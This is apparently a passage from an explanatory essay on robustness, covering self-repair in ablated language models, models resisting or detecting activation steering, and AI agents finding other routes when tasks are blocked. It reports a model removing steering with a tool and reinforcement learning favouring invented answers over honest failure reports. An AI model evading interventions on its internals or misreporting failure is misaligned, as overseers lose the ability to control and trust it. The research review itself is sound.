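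An earlier soft robot uses a sensor to coordinate its movement. In *Gait control in a soft robot by sensing interactions with the environment*, each segment of a caterpillar-like body contracts rhythmically, and the designers wrote a rule that shifts the segment's timing according to how much the ground deforms its leg. The robot switches between inching and crawling when its points of contact change. In the hopping robot, pressure and body movement coordinate the limbs without such a rule, so contact with the ground can replace both the sensor and the calculation.

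The drawback is that builders can't easily change the resulting movement. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025) notes that the dynamics of such oscillators are fixed by their physical design, and that small manufacturing differences disrupt synchronization as the number of oscillators grows. The coupled-oscillator model has the same limit, because limbs synchronize only if the coupling is stronger than the difference between their natural rates. Extra mass on the hopping robot helped it tolerate unequal air flows.

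Contact with the terrain does not direct a robot to a destination, though. Max Polzin, Josie Hughes and colleagues built GOAT, a robot that changes shape to suit the terrain. In the ETH Board's *Morphing robot turns challenging terrain to its advantage*, Hughes says that such robots could work with "minimal perception and planning systems", so they would still need some of both. Comoretto and colleagues likewise added two light sensors to their own robot because its encounters with obstacles had random outcomes. Each sensor switches on the limb on the opposite side. The robot then turned when only one sensor detected light, hopped forward when both did, and followed a person carrying a lamp.

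With its sensors, the robot steers toward light, so an experimenter could give it a version of James's test by placing the U-shaped obstruction between it and a lamp. The obstruction would be low enough for the light to pass over it. To get out, the robot would have to turn away from the lamp while its sensors kept turning it back. If the jostling against the wall were too weak to overcome this steering, the robot would stay there like the filings against the card, even though the same robot can escape without its sensors.

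## Language models that still answer correctly with a component removed

Language models allow a far more exact test than switching off units in the motorized solids, because an experimenter can read and overwrite any number inside a model while it runs.

### Layers that add to a shared sum

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

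Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, 4,096 of them in the model Llama 3.1 8B. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two more lists to it:

new sum = old sum + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) output comes from thousands of *neurons*, which work on one token's list at a time. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. A layer can't delete anything from it, only add something that cancels what is there. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the sum to a standard size, and a final set of weights turns it into logits.

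Because the end result is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the logit of the right token. This *direct effect* leaves out the component's influence on later components. To measure the whole effect, researchers ablate the component by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

If a component is ablated and no later component responds, the correct token's logit should fall by exactly the ablated component's direct effect. Often it falls by less, and the difference is called *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, something has made up for the other 0.3.

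### A later layer makes up for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family and tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect on the output would have done alone. They had expected more damage, since later layers that relied on the missing one would fail too.

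In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 increased its contribution to the model's preferred answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. When the researchers ablated middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

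Researchers had seen similar behaviour in the small model GPT-2 and suspected that *dropout* had caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. If dropout was the cause, the robustness had been trained in. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, and its training rewarded only the right next token, so in the weaker sense its robustness was not designed in.

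McGrath and colleagues also described two very simple circuits in which removing a signal x leaves the output unchanged. In the first, a later component always adds −x, so x has no effect on the output, which is zero with or without it. In the second, a backup adds nothing while x is present and supplies x when it is missing. Only the second is a repair in the ordinary sense of the word, but an experimenter who only deletes x and watches the output cannot tell the two circuits apart.

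### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive repair

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, among others. They ran the models on ordinary text and looked mainly at the 2% of tokens to which each head contributes most. Many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair, which on average made up for only part of the head's contribution. The amount varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head had originally contributed, in which case the right token scored higher with the head removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and they identified two that contribute.

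The first is the final normalisation. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but it also makes the sum of the components' outputs slightly smaller, and the normalisation scales that sum back up. If it does so by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimate, roughly, that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. No other component has taken over the head's function, and because the rescaling multiplies every token's logit by essentially the same factor, it can't move an answer that has fallen into second place back to first.

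The second mechanism is a weaker form of the first circuit described by McGrath and colleagues. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, their combined contribution is 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

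Rushing and Nanda also speculate that self-repair may occur because the running sum serves as a guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head didn't make its usual correction, the error would still be in the sum when it reached a later head, which would then correct it. When they added a head's own output to its input, as if the correction had already been made, some heads contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, which fits this explanation. But other heads contributed more, and some basic kinds of head don't seem to show self-repair at all.

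### A dose instead of a deletion

Deleting a component gives two measurements, with and without it, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a neuron whose opposition fades gradually. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu replaced the deletion with a signal they could turn down by degrees.

One study tested four models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) on short statements to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, a *core* of one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Setting the core to the value it has on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin between the right and wrong answers. In the three models examined more closely, the average verdict was still correct after this swap,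 for both true and false statements.

The *dose* is the strength of the core's signal. At dose 1 the core has its normal value, at dose −1 it has the value from the partner statement, and dose 0 is halfway between. For each of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, they then measured how much the component added to the margin at each dose. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

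contribution = own + gain × dose

*Own* is what the component adds when the core's signal is neutral, and *gain* is how strongly it responds to that signal. Take a component with an own value of 1 and a gain of −3:

| Dose | Core's signal | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | normal | −2 |
| 0 | neutral | 1 |
| −1 | that of the opposite answer | 4 |

In the intact model (dose 1), this component works against the right answer, with an effect of −2. If an experimenter neutralises the core (dose 0), the effect becomes 1. The component now supports the right answer and appears to have switched on as a backup, but neither number in its formula has changed. A real switch could give the same values at these two doses, so only intermediate doses can distinguish a switch from the linear formula. At dose ½, the formula predicts −0.5, whereas a switch would give either −2 or 1.

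One neuron in Gemma behaves much like the example. On true statements, it lowers the margin by 1.42 in the intact model and raises it by 0.47 after a full swap.

Measuring the dose also reveals a problem with ordinary ablation. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that neutral is 4. Overwriting it with zero is supposed to remove its signal, but this gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the signal for "false", and a dose of 2 on the false statement, twice the normal signal. Ahmad and colleagues attribute some of the noise in earlier studies to experimenters unknowingly giving every prompt a different dose.

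### How well the line fits

Of the 81 components, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*, and positive in 16. The ratio doesn't apply to the models as a whole, because the researchers chose components whose output visibly favours or suppresses words about truth and falsity. A reliable gain also doesn't show that a component's response is a straight line, since a curved response can have a reliable slope too.

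To test the shape of the response, they fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model. That rules out a sharp switch for most of the effect, but the responses bend slightly, and a gentle curve through the same three doses predicted the new points better than the line. Beyond dose −1, the responses level off.

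Two further results suggest that the gains are a permanent feature of the models. Versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions show the same responses. The researchers could also estimate from the weights alone which components would have the largest gains, by checking how closely the core's output lines up with what each component reads. The rank correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. This method gives the size of a gain but not its sign.

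Ahmad and colleagues examined three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because deleting a component usually shrinks the running sum, but swapping in the opposite signal may not. They say their result doesn't apply to deletions.

They also tested a task that other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob had lunch, Bob passed the bill to", the model has to supply "Ann". Some heads copy the name into the answer, and researchers had labelled others backups because they seemed to take over when the first group was ablated. Seven of the ten later heads fit the line, all with negative gains. The largest gain, −0.89, belongs to a head that lowers the score of whichever token currently scores highest. It is more than twice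 the gains of the other six combined, so most of the apparent repair in this circuit may come from that one head suppressing the answer less.

The GPT-2 result is less secure than the others. When the researchers refitted the lines without the intact model's measurements, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the swap cannot affect did pass.

### Whether released opposition is different from repair

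Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of an existing coupling and not a reactive process, but a fixed coupling can still be reactive. A heater that raises its output by a fixed amount for each degree below 20 follows a fixed line with a negative gain, and it responds to the cold. Later layers likewise read the current sum and adjust what they add to it, so they use feedback. This feedback operates within the calculation of a single token, unlike any correction a model makes as it writes a text.

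A component with a negative gain can still support the right answer. With an own value of 3 and a gain of −3, a component would contribute nothing at dose 1 and 3 at dose 0, which is what an engineer would want from a backup. One of the counterweights in Mistral has an own value of 0.302 and a gain of −0.083. It adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and about 0.30 when the core is neutral, so it helps in both cases, and helps more when the core's signal weakens.

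Unlike simple damping, a thermostat has a set temperature. A component that corrected errors, as in the shared-guess hypothesis, would similarly push towards the right answer. The strongest counterweight in Qwen, a single neuron, doesn't do this consistently. It still lowers the right answer's margin by about 1.8 when the core is neutral, and by a smaller amount after a full swap, while the rest of the model continues to favour the right answer. It begins to favour the right answer only when the researchers push the core further, enough to overturn the verdict. It seems to resist whichever answer is ahead, as friction resists the marble whichever way it rolls.

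The Gemma neuron doesn't fit that description, because it already supports the right answer after a full swap, when the verdict is still correct. To tell damping from error correction, an experimenter could add equal amounts of signal for the right answer and for a wrong one. Damping would resist both about equally, while error correction would resist mainly the wrong one.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Apart from the GPT-2 circuit, it covers one task, judged from a single token. They don't rule out components that don't respond to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The later attention layer that McGrath and colleagues saw increase its contribution might contain such components, or it might follow the same kind of line, but nobody has measured it at intermediate doses.

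### Why training would produce opposing components

McGrath and colleagues suggest that having one component cancel 70% of another's output might help a network during training, although it looks like a waste of both components. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the loss would do better, even without deliberate dropout. They call this a conjecture, and it explains backup components better than cancellation.

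Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers often partly reverse what the previous layer added, even in models that nobody has disturbed. They compared the list of numbers that each layer adds to the running sum with the list that the next layer adds, using a similarity score that runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Unrelated lists of this length would score very close to 0. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, with the reversal mostly in the first two thirds of the network.

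The reversal depends on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction as the missing output. The change was nearly linear. The worked example shows a similar pattern, with opposition at dose 1 and support at dose 0, but Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the running sum, not effects on an answer.

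This pattern develops gradually during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer promotes several candidate meanings and the next, after incorporating more context, suppresses the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might promote hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might suppress two of them. On this view, the opposition between layers helps the model process ordinary text, and tolerance of ablation is a by-product, like the intrinsic robustness biologists describe.

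They did not test this explanation, and it can't cover every case. GPT-2 is one of the two families in which neighbouring layers don't oppose each other, yet it shows self-repair. The explanation also doesn't account for why late components should push down a correct answer. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily, but that also needs testing. A direct test would be to train a model in a way that discourages opposition, and see whether it predicts text less well and whether it becomes more fragile.

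### Skipped and swapped layers

Transformers can also lose entire layers and still answer correctly. Some developers train for this with LayerDrop, which removes layers at random during training. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) describes both LayerDrop and studies of models without such training, in which later layers often contributed surprisingly little.

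The damage depends heavily on which layers are removed. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, after the removal of four layers, an eighth of the stack. Removing the last four raised it to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model. Three random selections of four layers from the Mistral model gave values from 8.7 to 134.7. Removing carefully chosen middle layers did little harm. A model can therefore lose many of its middle layers one at a time and still depend heavily on its final ones.

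In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied one layer's weights over another's in GPT-2-Medium and measured how far the predictions shifted. The shift was below 0.1 on his scale for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, but 2.6 for the first two layers. He also swapped the positions of two layers, which never did more damage than copying. In Qwen3-8B, removing a layer chosen by the swap test raised perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 9.6% when he chose a layer by how similar its internal activity was to another's.

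Garcia explains the results of exchanging layers by supposing that the order of nearby layers hardly matters. If each layer adds only a little to the running sum, a layer receives nearly the same input whether or not its neighbour has already run. This is enough to explain the results for exchanged layers, and perhaps for many skipped ones, without opposition or repair.

Opposition between neighbouring layers could still help a model tolerate a missing layer, because the next layer would have less to reverse. An experimenter could test this by skipping the same layer twice, first letting the next layer respond and then holding the next layer's output at its normal value, as with the clamped capsule in the thermostat. If the tolerance comes from the next layer reversing less, the model will do noticeably worse with the clamp, because the clamped layer will go on cancelling a signal that is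 no longer there. If the skipped layer added very little, the clamp will make almost no difference.

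## Language models that return to the question while being pushed off it

A language model can make up for a missing component within a single token. It can also recover over the course of an answer, because it reads everything it has written so far before adding another token. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by pushing models towards an irrelevant subject throughout each answer.

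### A push on every token

They used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text:

new sum = old sum + b × direction

The direction is a list of numbers as long as the running sum, and b sets the strength of the push. The researchers found directions with a recognisable meaning by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each of these directions is called a *feature*, and many features correspond to a subject, such as Hawaiian tourism. Adding a feature's direction makes the model more likely to write about that subject.

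The experiment used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. For each trial, the researchers picked a random feature unrelated to the question and added it at every token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100, compared with about 91 without steering. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

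Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all steered responses it started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. McKenzie and colleagues call this *endogenous steering resistance*. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. No model started again in any of 7,892 trials without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues' project page shows a trial in which Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being pushed with a feature for lists of human body positions. The model wrote that the method depends on the position of the body, and told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count each "ting" or "zap" they felt. After similar advice about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", said that these methods were not real, and explained probability as a branch of mathematics.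 The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics. The push continued during the second attempt, and the recovery was incomplete, like that of the regulated room that settles at 19 degrees in colder weather.

Such recoveries occur only in a narrow range of strengths, because a weak push leaves nothing to correct and a strong one reduces the answer to repetitive nonsense. The recoveries don't depend on the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers took directions from random Wikipedia articles instead, 3.6% of 278 responses recovered. That is only about ten responses, but it is the closest thing to a replication. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

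The judge counts only explicit restarts, so a model that returns to the question without saying so scores nothing. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge meant to count silent recoveries too, but dropped it because it gave high scores to responses in which a human rater saw little recovery. They also can't tell whether Llama-3.3-70B stands out because of its size, its design or its training.

### What triggers the restart

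A steered model might restart its answer because it detects the steering internally, or because the text it has just written is plainly off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers written under steering and had an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B continue them as its own. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, so the text alone can trigger a restart.

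The researchers add that the unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, which did so in only 2–3% of comparable runs. But those runs exclude answers in which the steered model corrected itself early, because such answers contain too little off-topic text to copy. The difference is small if the 7.4% from the main experiment is used instead. The models differed much more in how often restarting helped. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering, presumably because the steering also acts on the second attempt.

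The model gets feedback because its output becomes its input, but this feedback is unreliable. Even without steering, the model failed to restart after at least 86% of the off-topic openings, although it may sometimes have returned to the question without saying so.

The test shows that visible text is enough to make the model announce a mistake, but it doesn't show that the text is necessary. To look for an internal trigger, an experimenter could keep the steering on and, as soon as the model writes an off-topic sentence, replace it with an on-topic one. If the model still announced a mistake, something other than the text would have to be the trigger.

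### Staying on the question afterwards

After a restart, the push continues, and the model often stays on the question anyway. The on-topic text it has just written could explain this, since models tend to continue in the way a text has been going. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 episodes of successful recovery:

| Steered text | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Written with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
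| Written after an on-topic opening from an unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

Text after a restart scores 46 points above the baseline, and an on-topic opening accounts for about 22 of those points. The researchers regard the rest as the main thing left to explain. The model's own correction may be a stronger guide than a generic opening because it describes what went wrong. Internal mechanisms may also help, or the model may use the push as a clue to what to avoid.

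However, the comparison favours the restarts because all 447 episodes improved by definition, while the second row includes continuations that went badly. About half of all restarts under steering fail. If the failures scored as low as the baseline, the average over all restarts would be about (54.5 + 8.7)/2 = 32, hardly more than the 30 points that an on-topic opening gives. Nobody has reported what the failures score on this scale, so the unexplained half could be real, but selection alone might account for it. A fairer test would cut every restarted answer, including those that failed, just after the words that announce the mistake, and let the steered model continue from there many times.

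### Silencing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They paired its normal answers with the wrong questions and found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs. Silencing all 26 during steering cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Silencing random features that were equally active did not reduce either rate.

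The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because there were nearly 5,000 responses on each side. A second test, on 20 new questions, provides much weaker evidence. The researchers report that silencing features cut successful restarts in that test by 30–45%, but their figures for silencing all 26 together show a fall of only 24%, from 5.0% of responses (about 12) to 3.8% (about 9).

The features' role is less clear. About half respond more to mismatched answers, as a detector of off-topic text should, and the rest respond equally or more to matched ones. Silencing only the eight that respond more to matched answers reduced restarts about as much as silencing the other 18. Some features have labels such as "hesitation and uncertainty markers", so silencing them might remove the model's ability to write a correction while leaving any detector intact. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to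 have found a monitoring circuit.

The 26 features were also 4.4 times as active before a restart as in answers that were correct from the start. But the correct answers contained no off-topic text for the features to respond to. Comparing the restarts with steered answers that went off topic and never restarted would show whether the activity is related to restarting.

### Internal monitoring or a learned habit

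When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off-topic, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so it made the model try more often but didn't make each try more likely to work. Recovery under this instruction is also no longer undesigned, because the prompt asks for it.

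Training had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers containing off-topic text, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained it only on the part from the admission onwards, and never under steering. With more of these examples in training, the model restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that succeeded stayed flat. The extra attempts raised successful restarts from 0.4% to as much as 18.3% of all responses, more than Llama-3.3-70B achieved with the instruction. The training answers covered the same 38 questions, which may have helped if the tests reused them. Even so, a small model that has learned to write corrections after off-topic text can recover under steering, even though it was never steered in training.

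*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) suggests that models often lack the habit of correcting their own errors. Tsui inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often 14 models still reached the right result. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the user's error and 28% with its own, its *blind spot* is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct these errors but seldom started to. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no correction words, whereas in two datasets written by reasoning models it contains 30 and 170. Training on 5,306 examples of correction cut the blind spot by 76%. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to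 10.8% of them, so inserted errors may exaggerate the effect.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on why models write so many self-corrections, takes this view furthest. It argues that "wait, let me reconsider" works by making other lines of reasoning more likely to follow, and that a model has no internal representation of changing its mind. The first claim agrees with Tsui's result. The second is too strong, because McKenzie and colleagues found features labelled as being about mistakes and apologies that become more active before the model writes the correction.

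There is also direct evidence that some models can detect steering internally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a concept into its activations. It sometimes reported an injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to injected directions and suppress other features that would make the model answer "no". In one setting, the model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. The version without chat training said "yes" about as often with an injection as without.

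In those experiments, though, somebody asked the model about injections, and reporting a push is different from resisting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model with 32 billion parameters usually denied any injection even when its activations carried a clear signal of one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report steering, and the best detected 95.5% of injections. The five they tested on factual questions all became easier to steer into wrong answers. For Gemma 2 9B, this steering succeeded 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained models still gave fluent wrong answers.

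*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) comes closer to showing a link between detection and action. The study gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removes steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong steering in a negative direction, but on only about 7% under random directions and 4–5% under positive ones, so it was not responding to interference in general. These rates alone don't show whether the model responded to its internal state or to the negative text that the steering produced.

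A learned habit is the simpler explanation for the restart. It still requires a check, because the model restarts after off-topic text and did not do so in thousands of normal answers. But the check can compare the text with the question, without access to the model's internal state. Internal state may still contribute to what follows the restart, although the main evidence for this comes from the 447 selected successes. The restart itself may be ordinary learning, if Llama-3.3-70B's training data contained similar corrections. Finishing the answer while the push continues is the part that was not designed in, in the weaker sense.

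### Where the recovery gives out

A model's earlier text is part of its state, so a long enough mistake can move it out of the basin of attraction of the right answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions to competition mathematics problems, cut each at ten points, and had the reasoning model Qwen3-4B continue 16 times from each cut. In the paper's examples, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but beyond some point its success rate fell sharply and stayed low. McKenzie and colleagues saw no such fall with openings of up to 2,000 characters, perhaps because advice about standing positions is easier to recognise as wrong than a faulty step in a proof.

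A model can reach the right answer after an inserted error without correcting the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes self-correction from *silent bypass*, in which the model gets the right answer without depending on the written reasoning. Steering can also fail without the model recovering from it. In an informal test in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer that the steering was meant to produce.

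Steering can also suppress expressions of doubt, such as "wait", which may be a model's easiest way to return to the question. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt and removed 99–100% of detectable doubt, and the effect did not weaken up to the 50th paragraph. Steering in random directions at the same strength had little effect.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest training models while the steering is on, to see whether they learn lasting resistance instead of restarting more often. One developer has tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model, *steer-full_3b*. According to JacoDuToit's documentation for the model, correct answers under unfamiliar steering rose from 0% to 4%.

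## AI agents that find another route when a task is blocked

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to *tools*, which are programs that read files, run commands, query databases or operate websites. Unlike a steered model, which gets feedback only from its own text, an agent also gets results from these tools. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads everything so far before writing its next request. This continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns.

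*When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight and typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It identified the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. An open-loop script would have kept typing into the wrong page.

This feedback reaches the model only as text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the software that runs language models and passes messages to them, and found none that rewrites or annotates a failed tool result. If a tool returns half a table without an error message, nothing marks the result as a failure.

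### Rewarding success without specifying a route

Developers often train agents with *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores the final results. Training then makes the steps of the better attempts more likely. Nobody tells the model which tool to use or what to do after an error.

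Such a reward can favour persistence. Suppose that after a failed call, trying another tool leads to success 30% of the time and stopping never does. Attempts in which the agent continues receive more reward on average, so training makes it more likely to continue, whatever the other tool is. But the reward can also favour guessing. If an invented answer is right 5% of the time and an honest report of failure receives no reward, training favours the invented answer unless the checker penalises wrong answers more than missing ones.

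Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after GRPO. They put both versions in the same position partway through a task, sampled 16 next actions from each, and scored them. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing an icy grid, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, a programming task, they ran the code against tests. They then repeated the comparison just after inserting a wrong action:

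| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained version acts better, ordinary positions | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained version acts better, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained version completes the task after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Untrained version completes the task after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |

At ordinary points in a task, the trained version's actions were on average no better than the untrained version's. It did better after errors and late in a task, but this advantage shrank, or on some tasks reversed, when the agent had few turns. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the score for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the score for single steps fell by 0.097. This is a poor trade-off where mistakes can't be undone, as in many financial operations.

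Training did not reward recovery itself, so this is robustness in the weaker sense. But the model makes mistakes during training, and an attempt that succeeds despite a mistake earns the full reward. The training therefore already included similar disturbances, as it did for the cellular automata that learned from a pool of their own flawed pictures.

Agents can also persist too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained on longer example runs kept going longer, which helped on tasks that required recovery and hurt on easier ones. On one easy task, an agent trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained on longer runs succeeded in three of eight and took almost twice as many steps. On another, the agent trained on longer runs often wrote a working script, found a small formatting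 flaw, and broke the script while trying to fix it. Other agents stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked agents to find between 10 and 100 items in a code repository. They did much worse at the larger targets, partly because they stopped early or submitted duplicates.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

A change that makes the agent's usual method fail is a harder test than a wrong move. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 solve computer tasks and then list the assumptions behind its successful runs, such as that a certain directory accepts new files. They changed the environment to break one assumption but left the instructions and grading the same. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once.

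Seven models attempted 140 pairs of tasks from one of the three collections, five times each:

| Model | Success, original | Success, altered | Altered as share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% |
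| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% |

The better models found another route most of the time, and hardly any run succeeded by avoiding the altered part altogether. Skill at the original task doesn't guarantee the ability to find another route, since GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 before the task was altered and much worse afterward.

The main difficulty is working out what has changed. When Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instructions, without saying what to do about it, the models regained 72% of the lost performance on average. Models also did not always act on a change they had recognised. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, according to a judge model, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated what had already failed.

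Singh and colleagues also retrained a model with and without the disturbance. Each version of Qwen3-8B trained on the same number of tasks:

| Training | Success, original | Success, altered | Altered as share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, original environments only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO (another method), original environments only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
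| GRPO, half the environments altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

With GRPO, rewarding success in unaltered environments made the model better at the tasks but no better, proportionally, at coping with changes to the environment. ECHO did somewhat better, so the result depends on the training method. Training in altered environments made the largest difference, but robustness gained this way is largely designed in.

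This seems to conflict with the better recovery that Zhu and colleagues found after GRPO, but the disturbances differ. An agent makes wrong moves throughout its training, so it can learn to correct them. If writing files to a directory has always worked, the agent has had no chance to learn what to do when it fails.

Many developers now train agents specifically to handle such events. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns an agent's failed tool calls into extra practice at recovering from them. *DynaWeave* (2026) generates events that occur partway through a task, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 32.28 on a test of tool failures, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 32.19. Such training may explain much of a recent commercial agent's ability to recover.

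### Faulty tools

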